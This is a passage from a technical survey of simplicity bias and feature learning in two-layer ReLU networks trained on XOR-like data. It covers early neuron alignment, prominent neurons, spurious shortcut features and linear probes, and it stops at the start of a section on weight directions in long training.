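# Simplicity bias and feature learning in small neural networks over the course of training

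## Small networks, XOR data and what "simple" means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple features of their input when more complex ones would also predict the label. A feature is any property of the input that a network responds to, such as the colour of an animal in a photograph or the sign of one number in a list. Researchers have partly credited the bias for the success of neural networks, because preferring simple rules can keep a very flexible model from memorising noise. They have also blamed it for a common kind of failure. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that has to distinguish white swans from bears. Colour alone is enough to classify almost every picture correctly, except those of polar bears. Shape would work for those too, but detecting it takes a more complicated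 rule.

Nobody can define exactly what "shape" is in a photograph, so much of the theory uses small networks and artificial data instead. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s. The first two numbers determine the true label through exclusive-or (XOR), a rule that no straight line can express. The third number equals the label most of the time, and the rest are coin flips. If the third number matches the label in 90% of the training examples, a network that reads only that number is right 90% of the time, while one that uses the harder XOR rule is always right.

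LaBonte and Muthukumar found that, in their set-up, training picks up the easy cue first, and whether the harder rule ever follows depends on how often the cue fails. If a network learns the two at different times, would a copy saved partway through training cope better with data in which the easy cue no longer works?

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, the four possible inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ are the corners of a square. XOR gives opposite corners the same label, +1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and −1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The formula for the label is $y = -x_1x_2$.

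A linear classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Suppose some choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ classified all four corners correctly. The outputs at the two positive corners would both be positive, and the weight terms cancel when we add them, leaving $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The outputs at the two negative corners would both be negative and also sum to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. Since $b$ cannot be both, no line separates the classes.

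Data are linearly separable if a line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, can divide them correctly by label. Most early proofs of simplicity bias required linearly separable data or one-dimensional inputs. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) aimed to remove the need for separability, with XOR as their main test. They rotate the XOR square by 45 degrees, so that their $d$-dimensional points cluster around the unit vectors $e_1$ and $-e_1$, with label +1, and around $e_2$ and $-e_2$, with label −1.

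### The network, the loss and the training rule

The network in nearly all of this theory has one layer of hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \max(v_j \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Neuron $j$ has a vector of incoming weights $v_j$ and a single outgoing weight $u_j$. Its output is zero for inputs on one side of a flat surface through the origin and proportional to $v_j \cdot x$ on the other, a response called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network classifies $x$ by the sign of its output $f(x)$. Here "feature" means exactly the direction of $v_j$, because the direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to, while the length determines only how strongly it responds.

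Four neurons solve XOR exactly. LaBonte and Muthukumar write the solution as

$$f^\star(x) = \tfrac12\big(\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_2 - x_1, 0) - \max(x_1 + x_2, 0) - \max(-x_1 - x_2, 0)\big).$$

The first two terms add up to $|x_1 - x_2|$ and the last two to $|x_1 + x_2|$. The output is therefore ½(2 − 0) = 1 at (1, −1) and ½(0 − 2) = −1 at (1, 1), as required. The network needs at least four neurons, because a neuron of this kind that responds to some point outputs zero at the opposite point. Each of the two positive corners therefore needs its own neuron with a positive outgoing weight, and each of the two negative corners needs its own with a negative one. In the turned square of Tsoy and Konstantinov, the same solution is $|x_1| - |x_2|$, and its four incoming directions are $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$.

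That a solution exists does not mean training will find it. Training minimises a loss, here the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \ln(1 + e^{-z})$ averaged over the training examples, where $z = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. An output of zero costs 0.69, a right answer with $z = 3$ costs 0.05, and a wrong one with $z = -3$ costs 3.05. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step. Theorists often study the limit of very small steps, gradient flow, because a differential equation then describes the path:

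$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = \frac1n \sum_{i} g_i\, y_i \max(v_j \cdot x_i, 0), \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = \frac{u_j}{n} \sum_{i:\, v_j \cdot x_i > 0} g_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

In these equations, the speed of $v_j$ is proportional to $u_j$ and the speed of $u_j$ is proportional to the length of $v_j$, so a small neuron grows roughly exponentially, and one with a slightly higher growth rate ends up far ahead. The factor $g_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the update. It is ½ for every example while the output is near zero, and it falls towards zero once the network classifies the example correctly by a wide margin. If an easy cue already gives the right answer on 90% of the data, those examples soon have almost no influence on the weights, and the growth of the harder rule is driven mostly by the 10% on which the cue is wrong.

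### Where training starts

Doubling every weight in this network multiplies its output by four, so if all the weights start close to zero, the output is almost zero at first. The neurons must grow many times larger before they noticeably affect the output, and their incoming weights can change direction substantially during that growth. When the initial weights are large, small relative changes across many neurons are enough to fit the labels, and the incoming weights stay close to their random initial directions.

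This is the difference between rich and lazy training. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) describe a lazy network as one that learns no features from the data and behaves like a kernel machine, which is in effect a linear classifier on top of a fixed set of features. A rich network does learn features. The scale of the output matters as well as the scale of the weights. Shrinking the output pushes a network towards rich training, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the two regimes as ends of a continuum. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that when XOR training data left out one region of the input space, only rich networks gave correct answers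 there.

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume a small initialisation, so their theorems are about rich training. How much the starting scale matters in ordinary practice seems to depend on the optimiser. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial weights to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, cut the spread to 4.3 points, and a well-tuned SGD recipe removed it. Low-rate SGD is the closest of these to gradient flow, so theorems that assume tiny initial weights and gradient flow describe the kind of training in which the starting point matters most, whereas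 practitioners mostly train in other ways.

### What counts as simple

"Simple" has no agreed definition here, as Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more*. The paper lists half a dozen candidates, including low frequency, a small number of parameters, and how well a linear classifier can decode the feature from an untrained network. Five meanings matter most for what follows, and they do not all apply to the same kind of object.

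Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a data feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that needs only a single threshold has one piece. Their harder features, called slabs, place positive and negative examples in alternating bands along one coordinate, and $k$ bands need $k - 1$ pieces.

Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias for a trained network together with its data. A network is biased in their sense if the input has a subspace, with far fewer dimensions than the input itself, that meets two conditions. The network's output hardly changes when everything outside the subspace comes from a different example, and a second network trained only on what lies outside the subspace still predicts the label well. The second condition means that the first network ignored useful information.

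Tsoy and Konstantinov define simplicity by the hidden neurons. A network is simple when a small set of large neurons, which they call prominent, determines the output, and when the incoming weights of those neurons cluster in a few directions whose number does not depend on the width of the layer. This definition does not require the network to ignore useful information, and a network that fits their XOR-like data cannot do so. Swapping the first two coordinates of any positive example gives a negative example that is also in the dataset, with all other coordinates unchanged, so the other coordinates carry no information about the label. The same network can therefore be strongly biased in the sense of Tsoy and Konstantinov and not biased at all in the sense of Morwani and colleagues. On this data the few directions are the right ones, and changed data becomes a concern only when the directions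 a network learns include a misleading cue.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses a definition closely related to the neuron count, in which a function is simple if a network with few hidden units can express it. Two ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction can be replaced by one, so a layer of a thousand neurons whose weight directions form four tight clusters has about four effective units. The two definitions nearly coincide for two-layer ReLU networks, but the paper extends its definition to other architectures and uses it to track how functions change during training.

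The fifth meaning depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare rules by the number of bits it takes to write down the rule and then, with its help, all the labels:

$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $p$ is the rule, stated as a probability for each label, and $L(p)$ is the length of its description. Encoding each label takes 0.47 bits on average under the easy cue, which is right 90% of the time, and none under the XOR rule. If XOR took 100 more bits to describe than the cue (a figure picked only for illustration), the cue would give the shorter total up to about 213 examples, and XOR would beyond that. On this account, the preferred rule can change with dataset size while the features stay the same.

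Paren expects measures of simplicity to mostly agree outside carefully constructed functions. That may well be right, but this literature studies exactly those functions. One can compare, for example, XOR data that fill all four quadrants of the plane with a seven-band slab, one of the cases that Shah and colleagues use.

| What to count | XOR over four quadrants | Seven bands along one coordinate |
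|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces in the boundary | 2 | 6 |
| Input dimensions that the label depends on | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU neurons | 4 are enough | at least 5 |

The boundary for XOR consists of the two axes, so both coordinates matter, while the bands need six thresholds on only one coordinate. XOR is therefore simpler when simplicity is measured by the number of pieces in the boundary, but the bands are simpler when it is measured by the number of input dimensions used. XOR is also simpler by neuron count, because the output for the bands has to change sign six times along one coordinate. That takes at least six straight segments, and each neuron (here with its own threshold) adds at most one bend. So the claim that a network "prefers the simpler feature" can be true under one definition of simplicity and false under another, for the same network and data.

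### Learned first, relied on at the end, relied on more and more

Papers on simplicity bias also make different claims about the course of training, and readers often confuse them. One is that networks learn simple features before complex ones. Zhang and colleagues, for example, argue that networks pass through functions of increasing complexity. Another is that the finished network may depend on the simple features alone. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing one feature's values with values drawn from other examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label. If accuracy falls to chance when the simple feature is scrambled but stays the same when all the other features are scrambled, the network relies only on the simple feature. The third claim, distinctive to Tsoy and Konstantinov, is that reliance on a few features keeps growing as training goes on. They prove a version of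 it for XOR-like data under an assumption about a four-neuron network.

None of these claims implies the others. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the network learned the easy cue first and the XOR rule later, and it ended up correctly classifying even the examples on which the cue was wrong. The claim about order held there, but the claim about exclusive reliance at the end did not. A network could also settle on one cue early in training and depend on it to the same degree from then on, which would satisfy the first two claims but not the third.

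The claim about growth also depends on how growth is measured. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, the logistic loss still falls whenever the weights get larger, so almost any feature in use will grow in absolute size under continued training. Growth should therefore be measured by a feature's share of the total, or by how the network's answers change when the feature is scrambled. The first and third claims also seem to conflict, since it is odd for a network's function to become more complex while its neurons align along fewer directions. Part of the conflict is verbal, because the two claims are about different things, but some of it is about what networks actually do.

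### The network's own answers and a new probe

The easy cue in the opening example is a spurious feature, or shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the true rule. The feature that determines the label is called the signal. Examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group, and the others form the minority group. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group.

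Waterbirds, a common image benchmark, has the same structure. It consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. To find out what a network depends on, researchers test it out of distribution (OOD), meaning on data from a different distribution than the training data, such as pictures that pair birds and backgrounds at random.

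There are two ways to score such a test. The first is to measure the accuracy of the network as it is. The second is to freeze the hidden layers, discard the output layer, and fit a new linear classifier to the hidden activations using labelled OOD examples. This classifier is called a linear probe, and its accuracy measures how well the labels can be predicted linearly from the hidden activations, whether or not the original output layer used that information.

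A six-neuron network shows how far apart the two scores can be. Add to the exact XOR solution two neurons that read the third coordinate, with a large outgoing weight:

$$f(x) = f^\star(x) + 3\max(x_3, 0) - 3\max(-x_3, 0) = y + 3x_3.$$

The output is $4y$ on the majority, where $x_3 = y$, and $-2y$ on the minority, where $x_3 = -y$, so the network gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Setting the last two weights to zero is enough for a probe on the same six neurons to classify both groups correctly.

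Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image networks on "dominoes", pictures with an easy handwritten digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the two halves agreed in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of a test set with mismatched halves. A probe on their last hidden layer, fitted to data with all groups in equal numbers, still recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks, the hardest pair. On a version of Waterbirds whose training pictures all had matching backgrounds, a network scored 38.4% on its worst group and about 94% once plain grey replaced the background. That network had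 already trained on a large, general photo collection, so it did not have to learn about birds from Waterbirds alone.

Probes also have limits. *Freeze then Train* (2022) notes that it is unclear when training learns the true features well enough for a probe to recover them, and describes conditions under which the features come out worse than those the network had before training on the task. A good probe score also does not prove that training built the feature. A few dozen ReLU neurons with random weights are usually enough for a linear classifier to separate the four corners of the XOR square, so a probe can succeed on an untrained network.

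These findings bear on whether stopping training early helps. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to changed data. They test this by fitting a new logistic regression, on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, to the features of each saved copy of the network. If an earlier copy scored better, someone with labelled examples of the new data could use that result to choose which copy to build on. But the result would not show that the earlier copy predicts better without the new regression, which is what someone without labelled examples would need to know.

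## Proofs about early training: hidden neurons turn toward a few directions

When training starts from very small weights, the hidden neurons turn toward a few directions before the network's output differs noticeably from zero. These directions depend only on the training data, and they are the main features of a checkpoint saved soon afterwards. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove this for general data, and for the simplest XOR data one can work out the whole process by hand.

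### Each neuron on its own

In the equations for gradient flow, the hidden neurons influence each other only through the factors $g_i$, which depend on the network's output. If all the weights have size $\sigma$, the output has size of order $\sigma^2$, and $g_i$ differs from ½ by about as little. Setting $g_i$ to exactly ½ gives a simpler system:

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = G(v_j), \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = u_j \nabla G(v_j), \qquad G(v) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac12\, \phi(v, x_i)\, y_i.$$

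Here $\phi(v, x)$ is the neuron's response, which is $\max(v \cdot x, 0)$ for a ReLU. The equations for neuron $j$ no longer depend on the other neurons. All neurons follow the same function $G$, which is large when a neuron with incoming weights $v$ responds more strongly to positive examples than to negative ones.

The motion splits further, into turning and growing. Suppose the layers start balanced, meaning that $|u_j| = \|v_j\|$ for every neuron. Gradient flow keeps $u_j^2 - \|v_j\|^2$ constant, so they stay balanced, and no outgoing weight ever changes sign. With $\hat v_j$ for the direction of $v_j$ and $s_j$ for the sign of $u_j$,

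$$\frac{d\hat v_j}{dt} = s_j\,(I - \hat v_j \hat v_j^{\mathsf T})\,\nabla G(\hat v_j), \qquad \frac{d|u_j|}{dt} = s_j\, G(\hat v_j)\,|u_j|.$$

The direction of a neuron with a positive outgoing weight (a positive neuron, for short) moves uphill on $G$ over the unit sphere, and the direction of a negative neuron moves downhill. The neuron's size does not appear in the first equation, so smaller initial weights do not slow the turning, but they do make the neuron take longer to grow. At growth rate $\lambda$, a neuron needs time $\ln(1000)/\lambda$ to become a thousand times larger and twice that to become a million times larger. If the initial weights are small enough, the neurons therefore have time to turn before they affect the output.

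### The four-point case

Take one example at each corner of the rotated XOR square, $(\pm1, 0)$ with label +1 and $(0, \pm1)$ with label −1. A neuron's responses to the two positive points add up to $|v_1|$ and those to the two negative points add up to $|v_2|$, so

$$G(v) = \frac{|v_1| - |v_2|}{8}.$$

On the unit circle, $G$ has its maximum of 1/8 at $\pm e_1$ and its minimum of −1/8 at $\pm e_2$. Positive neurons therefore turn toward $\pm e_1$ and negative neurons toward $\pm e_2$. These are the four directions in the exact solution $|x_1| - |x_2|$. Once aligned, every neuron grows at the rate 1/8.

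Consider a positive neuron that starts at 45 degrees, halfway between the positive point $(1,0)$ and the negative point $(0,1)$. If $\alpha$ is its angle from $e_1$, then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = -\frac{\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha}{8}, \qquad \frac{d \ln|u|}{dt} = \frac{\cos\alpha - \sin\alpha}{8}.$$

At first the neuron responds equally to both points, so it turns without growing. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that $|u|$ is proportional to $1/(\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha)$. The neuron has therefore grown by a factor of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ when it reaches $e_1$, at time $4\sqrt2\,\ln(1+\sqrt2) \approx 4.99$. It stays there, because any overshoot would make it respond to the other negative point, $(0,-1)$, which would push it back. A neuron aligned from the start grows by a factor of about 1.86 in the same time. Both then grow at the same rate, so the neuron that had to turn remains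 about 24% smaller, however small the initial weights were.

### Prominent neurons

Unequal growth rates have a much larger effect than a late start. For example, the positive clusters at $e_1$ and $-e_1$ could hold 0.3 and 0.2 of the data, with 0.25 at each negative point. An aligned neuron's growth rate is half its cluster's share, so neurons at $e_1$ grow at 0.15, those at $-e_1$ at 0.10, and negative neurons at 0.125. When the fastest neurons have grown from size $\sigma$ to size $r$, a neuron at $-e_1$ has reached only $\sigma (r/\sigma)^{0.10/0.15}$. Its size relative to the fastest is then $(\sigma/r)^{1/3}$, which tends to zero as $\sigma$ does. The numbers below are for $r = 0.1$, with all neurons aligned from the start.

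| Initial size $\sigma$ | Time for the fastest to reach 0.1 | Relative size at $\pm e_2$ | Relative size at $-e_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 46 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 92 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 138 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The effect on the output is larger still, because a neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of its size. In the middle row, a neuron at $-e_1$ contributes 0.01% as much as one at $e_1$.

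Theorem 4.1 of Tsoy and Konstantinov generalizes this. Let $\lambda$ be the largest value of $|G|$ on the unit sphere, and let training run for time $T_1 = \frac1\lambda \ln(r/\sigma)$, with $\sigma = r^{1+\kappa}$ for a constant $\kappa > 0$. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the neurons divide into two groups. The prominent ones have size proportional to $r$, and their directions lie within $O(r^{\kappa})$ of a global extremum of $|G|$, where they grow at the full rate $\lambda$. Every other neuron $j$ has size at most $O(r^{1+\kappa_j})$, with $\kappa_j = \kappa(1 - \lambda_j/\lambda)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the growth rate in the direction it approaches. For rates of 0.10 and 0.15, $\kappa_j = \kappa/3$, which gives the cube-root gap in the example.

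Requiring a global extremum is a strong condition. With cluster shares of 0.3 and 0.2, only $e_1$ qualifies, and in the limit of vanishing weights the early network consists of detectors for a single cluster. All four XOR directions are prominent only because Tsoy and Konstantinov assume symmetric data. Their dataset is unchanged by reflecting either of the first two coordinates, reflecting all the remaining ones together, or swapping the first two, so the four clusters have equal shares. They show that the global extrema are then exactly $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$, provided that the radius of the clusters and the smoothing radius of the activation (explained below) add up to less than 1/6. A random sample would almost never produce an exact tie, but at practical scales a near-tie is enough. With shares of 0.26 and 0.24 and $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, the slower neurons still reach 59% of the size of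 the faster ones. The limit of vanishing weights exaggerates small differences between clusters, and directions missing from the early network may still emerge later in training.

### From tiny weights to constant size

Theorem 4.1 covers training only while the weights are still tiny. Theorem 4.4 extends the analysis until their size no longer depends on their initialization. The prominent neurons grow to a size of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, for a small constant $\varepsilon$, and stay within $\varepsilon$ of their extrema, while the others remain negligible. Since neurons that share a direction act like a single neuron, a layer of any width behaves approximately like a network with one neuron per captured extremum, so four neurons for the XOR-like data.

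As the output grows, the factors $g_i$ move away from ½, which turns the neurons away from their aligned directions by an amount proportional to the squared weights. The squared weights grow exponentially, so nearly all of this effect comes at the very end of the early phase. Its total is only of order $\varepsilon$, so the neurons stay aligned. The proof also needs the extrema to be regular, which means that no training point is nearly perpendicular to them. A neuron can then turn slightly without changing which examples activate it.

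The network can reach "constant size" before it has fitted the data. For the XOR-like data, the regularity condition and the small cluster radius force $\varepsilon$ below 1/12, and the proof's bounds keep the output below $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The average loss is then still above 0.65, compared with 0.69 at the start. The classification may already be perfect, since four equal groups compute a small multiple of $|x_1| - |x_2|$, which has the right sign at any scale. But most of the fall in the loss, and any effect it has on the features, comes after the point where this theorem stops. The limit of infinite training time needs a separate argument.

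Both theorems also assume that the inputs have length at most 1 and that the layers start balanced. They use a smoothed ReLU, which averages the ordinary response over a ball of radius $\xi$ around the input, because the corner of the ordinary ReLU can make the path of gradient flow ambiguous. The input dimension must be odd, because in even dimensions the smoothed response contains an arcsine term that the convergence proof does not handle. Tsoy and Konstantinov expect the result to hold there too. The four exact points above illustrate the theorems but do not satisfy their assumptions, because they lie in two dimensions and $e_2$ is exactly perpendicular to $e_1$, which regularity forbids.

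Tsoy and Konstantinov note that the smoothing parameter $\xi$ could be far below machine precision, which would make the network indistinguishable from an ordinary ReLU network in practice. But such a small $\xi$ could make the error term $r^{\kappa}$ shrink very slowly as $r$ decreases. The exponent $\kappa$ depends on how abruptly the pull on a neuron changes with its direction, and as $\xi$ shrinks this can grow like $1/\xi$ and drive $\kappa$ toward zero. If $\kappa$ were 0.001, the error term would fall to 0.1 only at $r = 10^{-1000}$. The theorems describe a limit, and they don't establish that a network with realistic initial weights is near it.

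Simulations are better evidence on that point. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained 4,096 ordinary ReLU neurons on XOR-like data in the plane, with an initial scale of 1/128. Almost all ended up in the four predicted directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. In a second run, they set the lines through the two classes' clusters 60 degrees apart instead of 90. The neurons again gathered at the extrema of $G$, but these no longer pointed at the clusters. They lay at right angles to the clusters of the opposite class, where a neuron doesn't respond to that class's examples at all but still responds to those of its own class. A network therefore first learns the directions with the best contrast between the classes, which need not point toward a typical example of either class.

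### How many neurons it takes

A direction becomes a feature only if at least one neuron starts at a point from which $G$ moves it to that direction. In the four-point case, a neuron ends at $e_1$ if its outgoing weight is positive and its incoming weights start in the right half of the plane. Each condition has probability ½, so a random neuron ends at $e_1$ with probability ¼, and the same is true of the other three directions. All $m$ neurons miss a given direction with probability $0.75^m$.

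Tsoy and Konstantinov combine the four directions into a bound that, in this idealised case, is $(1 - 0.75^m)^4$. It gives about 22% for 4 neurons, 79% for 10 and 99% for 20. The product treats the four captures as independent, which they are not, since a neuron that goes to one direction is lost to the other three. Counting exactly gives

$$1 - 4\left(\tfrac34\right)^m + 6\left(\tfrac12\right)^m - 4\left(\tfrac14\right)^m,$$

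or 9%, 78% and 99%. The 22% for four neurons is thus too high to be the lower bound that the lemma states, but the difference vanishes quickly with width. Twenty-one neurons bring the chance of missing a direction below 1%, and 53 bring it below one in a million.

The figure of ¼ also assumes that the clusters are tight enough for their dimension. The proof guarantees capture by $e_1$ only for neurons whose direction has a first coordinate of at least $\delta + \xi$, where $\delta$ is the cluster radius. Random directions in many dimensions have small coordinates. If $\delta + \xi$ is 0.1, the guaranteed chance per neuron is about 8% in 101 dimensions and about 0.04% in 1,001. Other neurons may still be captured, but the lemma does not cover them. Learning XOR is harder when the samples are noisy and have many irrelevant coordinates.

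The idea that extra neurons help by covering more starting directions appeared earlier in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2018). They trained only the first layer of a network on the four XOR points, with half of the outgoing weights fixed at +1 and half at −1. With two neurons of each sign, the smallest number that can express XOR, they proved that gradient descent fails with probability at least 0.75. The two positive neurons must start on opposite sides to cover both positive points, which happens half the time. The same is true of the negative pair, so success has probability at most ¼. This agrees with the 9% above, because four random signs split two and two with probability 37.5%, and a quarter of that is 9.4%. With more than 16 neurons of each sign, training succeeds with probability above 99%, and the weights cluster around the four data points.

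In that problem, a narrow network cannot fit the training data. Brutzkus and Globerson also built a problem in which a narrow network can fit the training data without learning the true rule. Each input is a row of number pairs, and its label is positive if any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If every positive training example contains both patterns, detecting one of them is enough to classify the training set. A small convolutional network with two filters of each sign then has at least roughly a 69% chance of reaching zero training error with an incomplete rule. With at least 120 filters of each sign, the network almost always finds the true rule. They also tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They grouped the 120 filters of a trained network into four clusters and used the cluster centres as the filters of a four-filter network. After they retrained the later layer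 and the filters' offsets, the small network nearly matched the large one.

So the extra neurons helped find the directions, and most of them were redundant afterwards. Width alone also doesn't protect against shortcuts, because if a misleading cue is one of the global extrema of $|G|$, a wider network is more likely to find it.

### Other proofs of early alignment

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly introduced the function $G$ in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to fit five points in a zigzag. From small initial weights, the network usually joined the points with straight lines, but larger initial weights produced a much more complicated curve. Their explanation was that the neurons first align with the local maxima and minima of $G$, which they called extremal vectors, and only then reduce the loss. They therefore argued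 that, as the initial weights approach zero, a given training set allows only finitely many final functions, whatever the network's width.

Maennel and colleagues also noticed that the neurons become relevant in order of their growth rates. But they worked in the limit of small starting weights and did not bound the error for any actual starting size. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) pointed out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that this leaves a gap, because alignment takes time and the approximation holds only while the weights are small. Earlier proofs that the neurons align before the weights grow too large covered only very restricted data, such as inputs all at right angles to one another.

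Min and colleagues closed the gap for a less restrictive but still favorable class of data, in which inputs with the same label point in broadly similar directions and inputs with different labels point in broadly opposite ones. XOR is outside this class, since $e_1$ and $-e_1$ have the same label but point in opposite directions. If $n$ is the number of examples and $\mu$ is the smallest correlation between two inputs, in absolute value, alignment takes time of order $\log n / \sqrt\mu$. The initial weights must also be extremely small, of order $\exp(-\frac{n}{\sqrt\mu}\log n)$ or less. For 100 examples and $\mu = 0.25$, this is about $10^{-400}$, leaving out the unknown constants, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Their experiments on MNIST illustrate the same alignment from ordinary small random weights, so alignment probably doesn't need weights as small as the proof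 requires.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, handle the exact ReLU, any input dimension, and both regression and classification. They give an explicit threshold for how small the initial weights must be. It does not depend on the width, so their result also holds for infinitely wide networks. They assume inputs in general position and a $G$ without saddle points, which are directions from which $G$ rises one way and falls another. A neuron can stay near a saddle point for arbitrarily long. A second version of their theorem allows saddle points under a stronger condition on the neurons. They prove alignment with local extrema but, as Tsoy and Konstantinov point out, do not compare growth rates, so their result does not determine which aligned neurons will dominate. Tsoy and Konstantinov make that comparison but give no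 threshold for the initial weights.

Boursier and Flammarion also show that early alignment can permanently prevent a network from fitting its training data. Their example is a regression on three points in a V shape, with inputs near −1, 0 and 1 and targets near 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons could fit these points. But $G$ has only one extremal direction here, and a neuron in that direction responds to all three points. All the positive neurons turn toward it, and together they compute a straight line on these points. Training then converges to the best straight line, which is roughly horizontal at height 2/3. Bending the line would take a neuron with a negative outgoing weight, but starting to grow one in any direction raises the loss. Even infinitely many neurons do not help. On XOR the early directions happen to be sufficient for the task, but the mechanism does not guarantee this in general.

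### Deep networks

In a network with more than two layers, a neuron's input depends on weights that are also changing, and no single function of one neuron's direction describes the start of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyze all the weights together. The gradient is zero when every weight is zero, but the loss is not at a minimum there, so training from tiny weights starts near a saddle point. An escape direction is a pattern of weights across all layers that grows at its own speed without changing its proportions. In a two-layer network, the fastest escape direction puts all the weight on neurons at the global extrema of $|G|$ and has speed $\lambda$, so prominent neurons are the two-layer case of this idea.

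Bantzis and colleagues prove that, for deep ReLU networks, the fastest escape direction is nearly rank one in its later layers. A rank-one weight matrix passes on a single combination of its inputs and discards the rest. In layer $\ell$, the second-largest singular value (how strongly the matrix transmits its second most important combination) is at most of order $\ell^{-1/4}$ times the largest. This bound shrinks slowly with depth, and its constants are large. They give an example with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, in which a three-layer network can escape at speed ½. If deeper networks escaped no faster than that, the bound would become informative only after about 115,000 layers.

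The same example shows why the theorem exempts the early layers. If all three weight matrices must have rank one, the best speed is $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. The faster solution has a rank-two first layer, with neurons at $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$ that the second layer combines into a multiple of $|x_1| - |x_2|$. The fastest known way out of the saddle therefore uses the XOR features, even though the dataset is different. In experiments, wider networks found this solution more often, but it remains a conjecture that wide networks find the fastest escape in general.

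For networks of realistic depth, the evidence is empirical. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights. After it left the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training, so the early restriction to a single direction loosened in this network.

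## Proofs about long training: the few directions take over

By the time the hidden neurons have turned toward a few directions, the network has barely begun to reduce its loss. For XOR-like data, Tsoy and Konstantinov analyze the rest of training in the limit of infinite time. They prove that all directions except the original four then lose their share of the weights, provided that a network of only four neurons behaves as they expect. The proof relies on the fact that the logistic loss keeps the weights growing long after the network has classified every training example correctly.

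### Why the weights keep growing

Let $z_i = y_i f(x_i)$, which is positive when the network classifies example $i$ correctly. For a two-layer network, gradient flow changes the total squared weight at the rate

$$\frac{d\|\theta\|^2}{dt} = \frac4n \sum_i g_i z_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_i}}.$$

The right-hand side is positive when every $z_i$ is positive, so the weights grow without limit. They grow very slowly, however, because $g_i$ shrinks exponentially as $z_i$ rises.

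The four exact XOR points illustrate how slow this process is. With one aligned neuron per point, the output $z$ at each point follows $dz/dt = z/(2(1+e^z))$. Raising $z$ from 1 to 5 takes about 80 units of time, from 5 to 10 about 4,900, and from 10 to 20 about 51 million.

Lyu and Li (2019) proved the general version in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Their theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. They assume the training loss at some point falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy. For a two-layer network, the squared norm of the weights then grows like $\log t$ and the loss falls like $1/(t \log t)$.

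### Where the direction of the weights goes

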